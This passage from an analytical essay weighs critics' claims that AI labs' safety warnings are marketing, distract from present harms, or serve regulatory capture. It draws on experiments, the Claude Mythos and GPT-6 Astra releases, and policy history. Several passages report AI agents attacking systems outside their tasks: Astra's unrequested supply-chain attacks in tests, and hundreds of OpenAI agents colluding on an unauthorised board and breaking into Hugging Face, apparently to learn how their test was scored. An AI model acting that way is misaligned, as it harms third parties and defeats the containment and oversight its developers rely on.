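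The fourth step is reasonable if the third is true, because we should give less weight to a statement that somebody would have made anyway. But a company also has a commercial reason to call its product safe, so a reader who discounts its warnings for that reason should also discount its reassurances.

The fifth step does not follow. If a warning is worthless as evidence, the reader should rely on the other evidence, which may still support the view that the danger is real. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the odds of danger after a warning equal the odds before it multiplied by the chance that the lab would warn if the danger were real, divided by the chance that it would warn if the danger were not real.

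Suppose a reader thinks a danger is 10% likely, which is odds of 1 to 9. An honest lab might warn 80% of the time when there is a danger and 20% of the time when there is none. Its warning multiplies the odds by four, to 4 to 9, and raises the probability to about 31%. Another lab might warn 90% of the time in both cases, because warnings are good for business. Its warning doesn't change the odds, so the reader stays at 10%. A warning would lower the reader's estimate only if the lab were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was one, and few critics claim that.

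People who think the danger isn't real usually have other reasons. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, told a conference in New Delhi in October 2026 that it was ridiculous to claim that AI could wipe out humanity. According to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026), he said that such claims persuade investors that a company's technology must be very powerful. He also argued that engineers will make AI safe as they made aeroplanes safe, by repeatedly finding and fixing faults. Whether or not that second argument is right, it doesn't depend on AI companies' commercial motives.

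### What the warning-label experiments measured

Psychologists have studied how warnings affect demand, though not for AI. Their two rival theories are "forbidden fruit," in which people want a product more because they have been told to avoid it, and "tainted fruit," in which they want it less because it might hurt them.

In *Forbidden Fruit Versus Tainted Fruit* (1996), Brad Bushman and Angela Stack tested these theories on violent television films. They showed American college students one-paragraph descriptions of invented films and varied the warnings. According to Wren's summary in *Forbidden Fruit vs. Tainted Fruit*, the first of three experiments found that warnings increased interest in the violent films, especially when the warnings came from the US Surgeon General, the government's chief spokesman on public health. The second found that warnings appealed particularly to people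 high in reactance, the urge to resist being told what to do. The third found that a notice that a film contained violence attracted people more when it also advised discretion.

Later research makes the effect look fragile. Gosselt, De Jong and Van Hoof (2012), in *Effects of Media Ratings on Children and Adolescents*, noted that Bushman and Stack had printed their warnings in capitals between asterisks, next to only a short description. Shoppers instead see a colourful cover with a small symbol in the corner. The 2012 study showed 657 Dutch schoolchildren the covers of real films and games, with or without the usual age ratings and warning symbols, and found that the symbols did not make the products more attractive. It also described an overview of earlier studies, which had found a modest effect among males and almost none among females, with the attraction growing until about the age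 of 22 and then declining. Bushman and Stack's students were close to that age, whereas most people who buy software for a company are well past it.

A warning can also change what people choose without much changing what they want. Bushman (1998), in *Effects of Warning and Information Labels on Consumption*, offered 360 students three kinds of cream cheese. Students who read a Surgeon General's warning about heart disease wanted to taste the full-fat cheese about as much as students who saw no label. But when they had to pick one to eat, they tended to pick a lower-fat cheese than the unlabelled group did. The difference was small but in the intended direction.

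These experiments support the marketing argument less than they seem to. Bushman and Stack measured how much people wanted to see a film, not how powerful they thought it was, so the results provide little evidence about the argument's first step. The warnings also came from an outside authority that discouraged people from watching. A lab's chief executive who signs a statement about extinction isn't discouraging anyone from subscribing to his chatbot, so potential customers have nothing to rebel against. Finally, the film warnings concerned harm to the viewer, whereas a company that buys an AI model may expect most of the harm to fall on others.

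Gosselt and colleagues describe a related idea, commodity theory, which holds that people value a product more when it is hard or impossible to get. This could well apply to a withheld model such as Mythos, which only selected companies could use at first. Researchers could test directly whether warnings work as advertising by giving corporate buyers the same description of a model, with and without its maker's warning, and asking how capable they think it is and what they would pay.

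Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, suggested another mechanism in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times. Studies since the 1940s have found that people are more persuasive when they admit the weaknesses of their case, especially to educated or sceptical listeners. On this account, the warning makes the company seem honest rather than making the product seem powerful. This is probably a better explanation than forbidden fruit for how warnings would influence a finance director, though it also needs testing on AI.

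### Customers, investors and the public

The advertisements that AI labs pay to show consumers make AI look harmless and ordinary, which suggests that danger does not sell chatbots to the general public. Mother Jones (2026) described OpenAI's latest commercials, in which people get on with their lives and the chatbot never appears. In older commercials, Google's Gemini helped a man write his daughter's letter to an Olympic athlete, and Meta's AI helped a woman organise a book club. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and the empowerment of entrepreneurs.

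The case that fear influences investors and executives is stronger, and the clearest example is the warning about jobs. In January 2026 Amodei said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Though this is a threat to junior employees, an employer may take it to mean that half of a payroll is about to become unnecessary. Olson wrote in April that the prediction was hard to reconcile with the evidence, citing a survey of 6,000 executives in which 90% reported no effect of AI on employment over three years. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, although they found no widespread displacement.

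Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the labs, pointed out that Anthropic's valuation leapt after the Mythos announcement. The second step predicts this, but the timing alone does not show that fear caused it. Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026) reported Amodei's claim that Anthropic's revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of about 80 times in the first quarter, before the announcement. Growth like that would raise a company's value even without warnings. Investors may also have been impressed by the model's ability to find software flaws rather than moved by fear of it. The two are hard to separate in computer security, because even an honest warning that a model can break into most software also advertises that it is extremely good at programming.

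Some evidence also counts against the charge. The economist Noah Smith argued in his newsletter Noahpinion that telling people a product might destroy the human race is a terrible way to sell it. Serazio himself calls AI deeply unpopular, citing a survey the Pew Research Center published in June 2026. Some people have urged Anthropic to run a more cheerful campaign.

Amodei accepts that AI is unpopular and considers this a serious problem, but he denies that warnings are the main cause. In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced in August, Amodei blamed a decades-old distrust of companies, governments and the technology industry. He thought a glossy campaign would not help, and that the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. His view of the cause is convenient for someone who has issued many of the warnings, but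 the polls do not refute it. People can dislike AI because of lost jobs, bad products or distrust of the people selling it, and a survey of general attitudes cannot show how much the warnings contribute to that dislike.

The second step is therefore plausible for investors and large customers, though the size of the effect is unproven, and it is doubtful for everyone else. A company might still profit from fear overall if a few large buyers and shareholders matter more to it than many annoyed voters.

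### Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. According to Anthropic, Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were zero-days, flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon, so that they could repair their systems before others had equally good tools.

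The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman interrupted his work on the war with Iran to call the decision a "terrifying warning sign". He wrote that if the tool became widely available, every criminal and terrorist organisation could hack any major infrastructure system. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, dismissed Anthropic's approach as "fear-based marketing". Altman had reason to belittle a rival's product, and in 2023 he had himself said that humanity faced existential risk. Both facts make him an unreliable critic, but they don't affect whether he was right.

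Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argued more carefully in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that Mythos's ability to find and exploit software vulnerabilities was neither new nor unexpected. Researchers had reported in 2024 that GPT-4 could exploit 87% of the known vulnerabilities they gave it. Mythos could also find unknown ones, but so could Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, which the company said had found more than 500. Newport described the increase from Opus 4.6's 66.6% to Mythos's 83.1% on a well-known computer security test as solid incremental progress.

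His figures can be read as more worrying than he suggests. A rise from 66.6% to 83.1% roughly halves the failure rate, from 33.4% of tasks to 16.9%. Finding thousands of unknown flaws instead of hundreds also matters a great deal to the people who have to fix them, even if it involves no new kind of ability.

Newport also cited unimpressed security researchers. One noted that the attack on the Firefox browser worked only with common protections switched off, and that it built on flaws Opus had found. In work led by Stanislav Fort, the company AISLE tested eight existing models on a flaw that Anthropic had publicised. All eight detected it, including small, cheap models that anyone could download. Newport listed a similar claim by the head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code, as a separate finding, but a reader replied below the essay that it was the same experiment.

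The same reader quoted a limitation from AISLE's own report. AISLE had shown the models the faulty code directly, often with a hint about what to look for, whereas an attacker starts with an entire program and no hints. AISLE therefore called its results an upper limit on what the small models could do unaided. It added that a well-designed system would narrow the search automatically, as its own product and Anthropic's both do. That might be so, but the experiment did not test it. Searching millions of lines for one mistake is a large part of the work, and it is harder than recognising the mistake in a short piece of code.

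If the sceptics were right that cheap models could already do much of this, then the danger was already widespread, and withholding Mythos protected people less than Anthropic implied. Newport accepted that language models had created serious security problems in recent years. He was criticising the claim that Mythos had suddenly changed the situation, but some of his readers may have drawn the more comforting conclusion that there was no serious problem.

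Newport recommended almost entirely discounting the companies' claims until somebody independent had checked them. Independent results soon followed. The UK government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of Mythos, and in May it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), in which the year's results on its security tasks were above the trend since 2024. METR measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete half the time. It estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and at least 16 for Mythos, at which point its tasks were too short for reliable measurement. These results count against Newport's suggestion that Mythos might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned to do well on a few benchmarks. They do not show that Friedman's fears were justified, because tests of this kind do not reproduce a well-defended power grid.

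In June, two months after the announcement, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public with added safeguards. Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that the world had not ended, that Anthropic had "tacked some guardrails on", and that anybody could now use the model for the right price. He pointed out that Amodei, his sister Daniela and Jack Clark had all worked on OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement in 2019 before they moved to Anthropic. In his view, they had been repeating the same "scare, hype, release" routine for seven years.

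The routine is real, but a sincere company would follow it too. A lab that believes a model is dangerous until others have prepared for it will warn people, give defenders early access, add safeguards and then release it. Anthropic said in April that Glasswing was meant to get software ready for an eventual release, so the June release did not contradict the April warning. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing how many of the flaws the Glasswing companies had repaired by June and how well the safeguards resisted attempts to get round them, because a company that only wanted attention would have had little reason to spend money on repairs or safeguards.

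Newport later called the labs' habit "doom trolling". According to Moneywise's *What’s ‘doom trolling’*, he meant that companies solemnly describe the harm their models will do while acting as though they could not prevent it. This complaint is more about responsibility than truth, and it would be most serious if the warnings were accurate.

### OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra

Within five months of Altman's remark, OpenAI limited access to a similar model of its own. On 1 September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. Two days later, OpenAI began a wider rollout of a version that refuses advanced hacking requests.

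A cynic could say that OpenAI had seen fear work for Anthropic and copied it. The announcement was certainly part advertisement, since OpenAI also claimed that Astra was the best model available for computer security, the same ability it was restricting. This is a fair example of Serazio's point that a warning and a sales pitch can be the same statement.

The UK AI Security Institute also found evidence of the risk when it tested an early version of Astra in simulated networks, with OpenAI's security filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other organisations rely on. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assigned task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gave the figure for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as 6.3%. The institute does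 not sell Astra, so the marketing argument is no reason to discount its result. The result still needs careful interpretation, because the attacks were simulated and ordinary customers do not get the model without its filters.

### Were the dangers invented?

By then, OpenAI's agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by themselves, had also carried out a real attack. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About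 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored.

It is hard to see this as publicity. The victim announced it before OpenAI knew that it was to blame, and the event showed that OpenAI had lost track of its own software. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. A company that wants to look powerful has much less to gain from admitting that its model broke into other people's computers than from saying that it could.

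The incidents show that current models can attack real organisations without anybody intending it, so critics cannot reasonably say that the labs made up the danger to computer security. But the incidents are weak evidence about extinction, which would require far more capable systems and many more failures. Ng saw the Hugging Face attack as a set of engineering problems to be solved, and he gave OpenAI credit for taking the security of its agents more seriously afterwards. Someone who fears extinction can accept nearly all of that and still doubt that engineers will solve the problems in time.

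A warning about encryption was much harder for outsiders to assess. The US National Security Agency said that leading AI companies had made discoveries that posed "a significant threat" to some of the methods used to encrypt data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies jointly urged organisations to move as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been briefed on something, called it a big deal and said he could not yet give all the details. However, Hindustan Times' *‘Do not ignore this’* reported that a second government statement, which the same agency had signed, said recent advances posed no immediate and widespread threat.

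The companies' behaviour does not fit the marketing argument very well. They recommended public standards from a government institute rather than one of their own models. Two days earlier, Anthropic had announced a cryptographic discovery and played down its practical importance, as did outside specialists. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* quoted experts who said that current encryption was not broken but that organisations should hurry. But cryptographers outside the companies and the government could not check how urgent the threat was, because the discoveries were secret and the official statements conflicted.

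## The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Even an accurate and sincere warning can do damage if it draws attention away from something more urgent. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited, and many critics say that talk of human extinction diverts them from people whom AI is already harming.

Some critics claim only that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, while others add that it is meant to. According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), Timnit Gebru has called talk of existential risk a diversion tactic by people who invest heavily in AI companies. As with the marketing charge, the talk could have this effect without being intended to, and most of the available evidence is about the effect.

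Before ChatGPT's release, experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had already said that stories about superintelligence might distract from pressing issues. One pointed out that such stories are very easy to tell, which doesn't mean that the greatest risk lies there.

### The critics' case

The charge became prominent in the week of the pause letter. The letter had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, and on 31 March 2023 Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on that paper published a reply through DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They wrote that it was "dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They listed harms already happening: companies exploiting workers and taking data without permission, a flood of synthetic media, and a few people gaining ever more power. They wanted the law to make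 companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products produce. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, such as gig workers, artists, and moderators traumatised by the material they filter.

They complained that the letter addressed none of these harms. That was too strong, because they endorsed its proposal for watermarks, which would help people recognise synthetic media. Watermarks would not, however, help underpaid moderators. Margaret Mitchell, another co-author, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

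In May 2023, after Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, Meredith Whittaker made a more careful version of the argument. In Slate's *A.I. Doom Narratives Are Hiding What We Should Be Most Afraid Of* (2023), she said she did not doubt that people like Hinton were sincere, but she was concerned that pointing to the distant future was "playing into the hands of the corporations" that people should worry about now. She also objected to how people decide which risks are big enough to matter, citing a Black man who went to jail because of a false facial recognition match. She argued that a society that acts only when a threat reaches its most privileged members treats threats to everyone else as unimportant.

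Hinton said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker answered in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’* that present harms are existential for the people who suffer them. Hinton, however, used the word to mean a threat to the whole species. He could also reply that extinction would kill the people she wants to protect, but that reply works only if the danger is real, and Whittaker sees no evidence that it is.

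Calling talk of extinction a distraction therefore partly assumes that the risk is small. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. If he is right, it makes sense to give that danger some attention even if other causes get less, whereas almost any attention to it is wasted if Whittaker is right.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, applies the charge to the labs' policies. She says Anthropic has concentrated on possible catastrophes since its first safety policy and neglected harm from current technology, such as chatbots' everyday errors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does describe itself as a "voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems". A company can deal with fraud and errors under other rules, so leaving them out of this policy does not prove neglect.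 The omission matters more if lawmakers copy the policy.

Khlaaf has also criticised the debate about AI and weapons. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that a focus on whether chatbots might help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons has "occluded a much-needed conversation" about how armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and the selection of targets. Commercial models learn from personal data, which could help a military user, including an adversary, find and track people. They suggest keeping military systems separate from commercial models and personal data.

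Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, repeated the complaint in September 2026, when the heads of the labs were again warning of catastrophe. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, she said that such warnings put Silicon Valley in a more comfortable position than arguments about data centres, surveillance or war. She said of military AI that "these systems are already used to kill people". The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* gives the example of Lavender, an AI tool that Israel's army had used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to a 2024 report by the journalist Yuval Abraham. The magazine argued that fear of AI escaping control helps people avoid thinking about AI that is "fully obedient to its human masters".

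Anthropic is a partial counterexample. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to cancel the company's $200 million Pentagon contract unless it relaxed its safeguards. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) cited a source who said the company would not give way on AI-controlled weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. So one of the labs that talk most about extinction risked money over two issues that Shoker says such talk distracts from. But Anthropic did not object to all military use. According to The Nation, the United States has reportedly used Anthropic's models in its war with Iran.

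### What the experiments found

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results. Between February and June 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

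One group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

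The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average rating, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted these values because they had registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of 69 tests would look significant by luck alone.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
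|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms (scale 1 to 5) | +0.28 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Immediate harms are likely within ten years (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occur (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

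The headlines made people more worried about extinction. If they also distracted people from present harms, the numbers in the other three rows should be negative, but only one is. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of 10, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study did not find this effect. A rough calculation from its unadjusted p-value suggests that any true fall among its participants was probably smaller than 0.2 points. However, the effect was not retested among Britons, who made up half of the second study's sample, because the third study included none.

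In every group of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to. This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make people forget about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such headlines. The participants were paid volunteers from an online panel, and each took part only once. They also did not have to choose between dangers, since they could rate every one a ten. The first two studies did ask people to rank outcomes, but the published conclusion rests on the separate ratings.

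Some people have claimed more than the study can show. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded from it that the distraction claim "simply is not true". In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Legislatures, newsrooms and foundations

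The charge is mostly about committees, editors and foundations, which Hoes and Gilardi did not study. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee that spends its morning on bioweapons has less time for hiring software. Editors also have limited pages, and foundations have fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, also distinguishes what individuals worry about from how institutions divide their resources, and treats the effect on funding and regulation as an open question.

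Whether the charge is right depends on how much talk of extinction increases the total attention that AI gets. Suppose a legislature holds 10 hearings a year on AI, all about present harms, and then talk of extinction leads it to hold more, with half of the new total about extinction. If the total rises to 20, present harms still get 10 hearings, but if it rises only to 12, they get 6.

Talk of extinction reached governments. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) noted in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that by the end of May 2023 the British prime minister's office had invoked the risk and a White House strategy document had mentioned it. That November, three of the four round tables on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit were about dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and the fourth was about democracy, human rights and fairness. The summit shows that extinction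 can take up most of an agenda, though Swoboda and colleagues think this emphasis is natural at an international meeting, just as a climate summit spends little time on local air pollution.

National and state governments, however, still acted on present harms. Five months after the extinction statement, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one about catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues use these cases to argue that the charge is largely unsupported. They are not neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but anyone can check their examples.

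Funding for some of the best-known critics also increased. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Gebru's institute $1 million over three years. In August 2023 it gave $1.1 million over two, a rise from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. Its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. These figures cover only two organisations and one funder. Foundations also often take months to decide on grants, so some of these may have been in progress before the pause letter.

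There is less evidence about news coverage. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis of Google searches in which interest in AI ethics held steady or grew in 2023. But searches are a poor substitute for a count of news stories. ChatGPT also made people curious about nearly everything to do with AI, so interest in present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The best evidence for the charge is the influence of labs' safety frameworks on legislation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that these frontier safety frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and part of the European Union's AI Act. This strengthens Khlaaf's complaint, because a lab's decision to concentrate on catastrophes can affect what a legislature covers. GovAI's account does not establish that these laws took the place of laws on present harms, which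 would count as distraction. The European act also regulates present uses such as hiring.

Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, before the alarm of late 2026. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, has since written that "our top priority in Congress" must be to rein in frontier labs and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. That would rank present harms lower, as critics of extinction talk fear. But this is one politician's social media post, and counting hearings, bills and grants from before and after the alarm would be a much better test of whether such talk draws attention away from present harms.

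### Shared causes, partly shared remedies

A common reply is that present and future harms have the same causes. The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) argues that AI worsens existing dangers, including war, surveillance and inequality, and that ordinary people need democratic control over the companies building it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) describes how today's systems could raise the risk of extinction from other sources. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that the field should not sharply separate catastrophic harms from other harms.

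Present harms and extinction risk may need different remedies even if they have the same cause. Biden's executive order fits the reply to the distraction charge well. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government and told agencies to deal with discrimination and fraud, though mostly in separate provisions. Because it was an order rather than a statute, President Trump was able to revoke all of it at once when he did so in January 2025.

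The bill that Newsom vetoed fits less well. It covered only catastrophic harm from the largest models, and he objected that smaller, specialised models could be just as disruptive. A facial recognition system is one such model, so the bill would not have helped the man in Whittaker's example. *Mind the Gap* makes a similar point about rules that apply only above a threshold of computing power, since an army can choose targets with a model below it.

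Remedies for present harms and for extinction risk overlap most where the problem is how a developer behaves. Independent testing, disclosure of training data and liability for damage would help against both biased products and dangerous ones. The overlap is much smaller where a product works as intended and the problem is how a police force or an army uses it. Developers also face some trade-offs. Swoboda and colleagues, who reject most of the charge, concede that removing biased and toxic text from training data might do little about existential risk.

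### The break-ins of 2026

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents is hard to fit into this argument. It was a present harm to the company where Mitchell was working when she complained that harms were being ignored. It was also a small-scale case of AI systems acting outside their makers' control, which people had warned about for years.

People on both sides have cited the break-ins as support. Shoker listed uncontrolled hacking among the subjects that the labs would rather avoid. Tristan Harris, who spent a decade warning about social media's effects on mental health, treats the break-ins as evidence for the larger warnings. In The Indian Express' *'We need to slow down'* (2026) he said that signs of AI acting on its own should be taken as seriously as the intelligence warnings before the attacks of 11 September 2001. A lifelong campaigner against war and racism wrote in Common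 Dreams' *The AI Emergency Is Already Here* that he had understood the danger only in the abstract until the break-ins. In his case a present harm drew attention to a future one, the reverse of the distraction that critics describe.

Since OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment in July, it is much harder to call loss of control purely hypothetical, as the *Stochastic Parrots* group did in 2023. The group's advice that accountability lies with the builders and not with the artefacts has held up better. OpenAI built both the agents and the environment that failed to contain them, which is easy to forget when people say only that the agents "escaped".

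The break-in also does not show that attention to loss of control helps everyone AI harms now. Better containment would protect Hugging Face, but it would not free someone the police arrested because of a false match. A lawmaker who responds only to the break-ins may neglect the people Whittaker was talking about.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he feared that AI was advancing faster than companies could control it, makes almost the opposite complaint. He told the Associated Press that the labs' talk in September was a way to "dissipate and redirect this political will" instead of using it to prevent a catastrophe, which would mean that the talk distracts from existential risk as well.

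## The charge of regulatory capture

Critics who suspect the labs of steering lawmakers disagree about whether the labs want more regulation or less. Some, mostly investors and people who work on open-weight models, say that frontier labs use fear to obtain rules that burden their rivals. Others, mostly safety campaigners and academics, say that labs use talk of safety to avoid binding rules. Both groups are describing regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to serve their own interests over the public's.

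### Stigler's theory and Yandle's bootleggers

The economist George Stigler set out the theory in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can subsidise them, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products or fix prices. The federal board that regulated American airlines, for example, had not admitted a new major carrier since 1938. Each airline gained enough from this to pay for lobbyists, while each passenger lost too little to organise against it.

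Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers profited from it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not have to cooperate. Politicians could repeat the Baptists' arguments in public while quietly receiving the bootleggers' support.

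In the AI version of Yandle's story, safety campaigners are the Baptists and labs are the bootleggers. But the story does not show that the Baptists were wrong about drink. A rule that profits a lab may also protect the public, so critics also have to show that it serves the public worse than some alternative the lab did not want. The best place to look for this is the rule's text, especially whom it covers, who chooses the auditor, and which other laws it removes.

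### Altman's proposal for licences

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create an agency to license the most capable AI models and withdraw licences from companies that broke its safety standards. He also proposed independent audits. Licensing is one of Stigler's standard examples of capture, since companies that already hold a licence gain whenever the agency turns an applicant away. But Altman also said that new rules should not hold back smaller companies, open-source models or researchers working at a smaller scale.

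That exemption protects a company only while it stays small. A start-up that wants to compete with OpenAI at the frontier would have to train a model large enough to need a licence, and would apply for it to an agency that OpenAI had advised from the beginning.

Marc Andreessen put the objection in Yandle's terms in *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), casting AI executives as bootleggers who wanted a cartel protected by the government from start-ups and open source. In October, Andrew Ng told the Australian Financial Review that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei by name of attempting regulatory capture.

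All three critics had commercial interests of their own. Andreessen's venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, and that December it led an investment in Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Ng runs a fund that builds AI companies. LeCun worked for Meta, which had begun giving away its Llama models. They had as much reason to oppose licensing as Altman had to propose it, so neither side's word is strong evidence.

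### Sacks's attack on Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks, who is also a venture capitalist whose business depends on start-ups, held the company mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging them. According to Daily Sabah, the accusation spread widely in the industry and the administration.

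Amodei replied a week later that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers. He also pointed to California's SB 53, the state law that Anthropic had supported most prominently, which Governor Newsom had signed in September. Its main duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that have both trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

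The text of this law supports Amodei. Sacks's account of the wider wave of state AI bills is also doubtful, because one company is unlikely to have inspired most of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 such bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted.

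Anthropic did have something to gain from SB 53, however. In its endorsement, it said that it and other frontier labs already followed similar practices, but that without a law labs might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It said the law would create "a level playing field". Anthropic therefore wanted its competitors held to practices it already followed, which would require little change on its part. But those competitors were OpenAI, Google and other large companies, and preventing them from disclosing less would also benefit the public, so both the self-interested and the public-spirited supporters of the rule (the "bootleggers and Baptists") may have been right to back it.

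### Cheaper open-weight models

By November 2026 the argument had moved from American start-ups to Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reported an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Open-weight models are also often cheaper to use. OpenAI and Anthropic had warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI reportedly supported a bill to restrict China's access to advanced chips.

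Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of the labs' call for slower development was "very suspicious". Max von Thun, of the Open Markets Institute's European branch, warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". Neither has an obvious financial stake in open-weight models, which makes them more credible on this point than Andreessen or Sacks. Their accusation is also more moderate, since both believe that the labs are genuinely concerned about safety but are also influenced by commercial worries.

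The break-ins could also explain the timing. The labs called for slower development in September, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Competition from China and the break-ins both became more serious over the same period, so the date does not show which mattered more.

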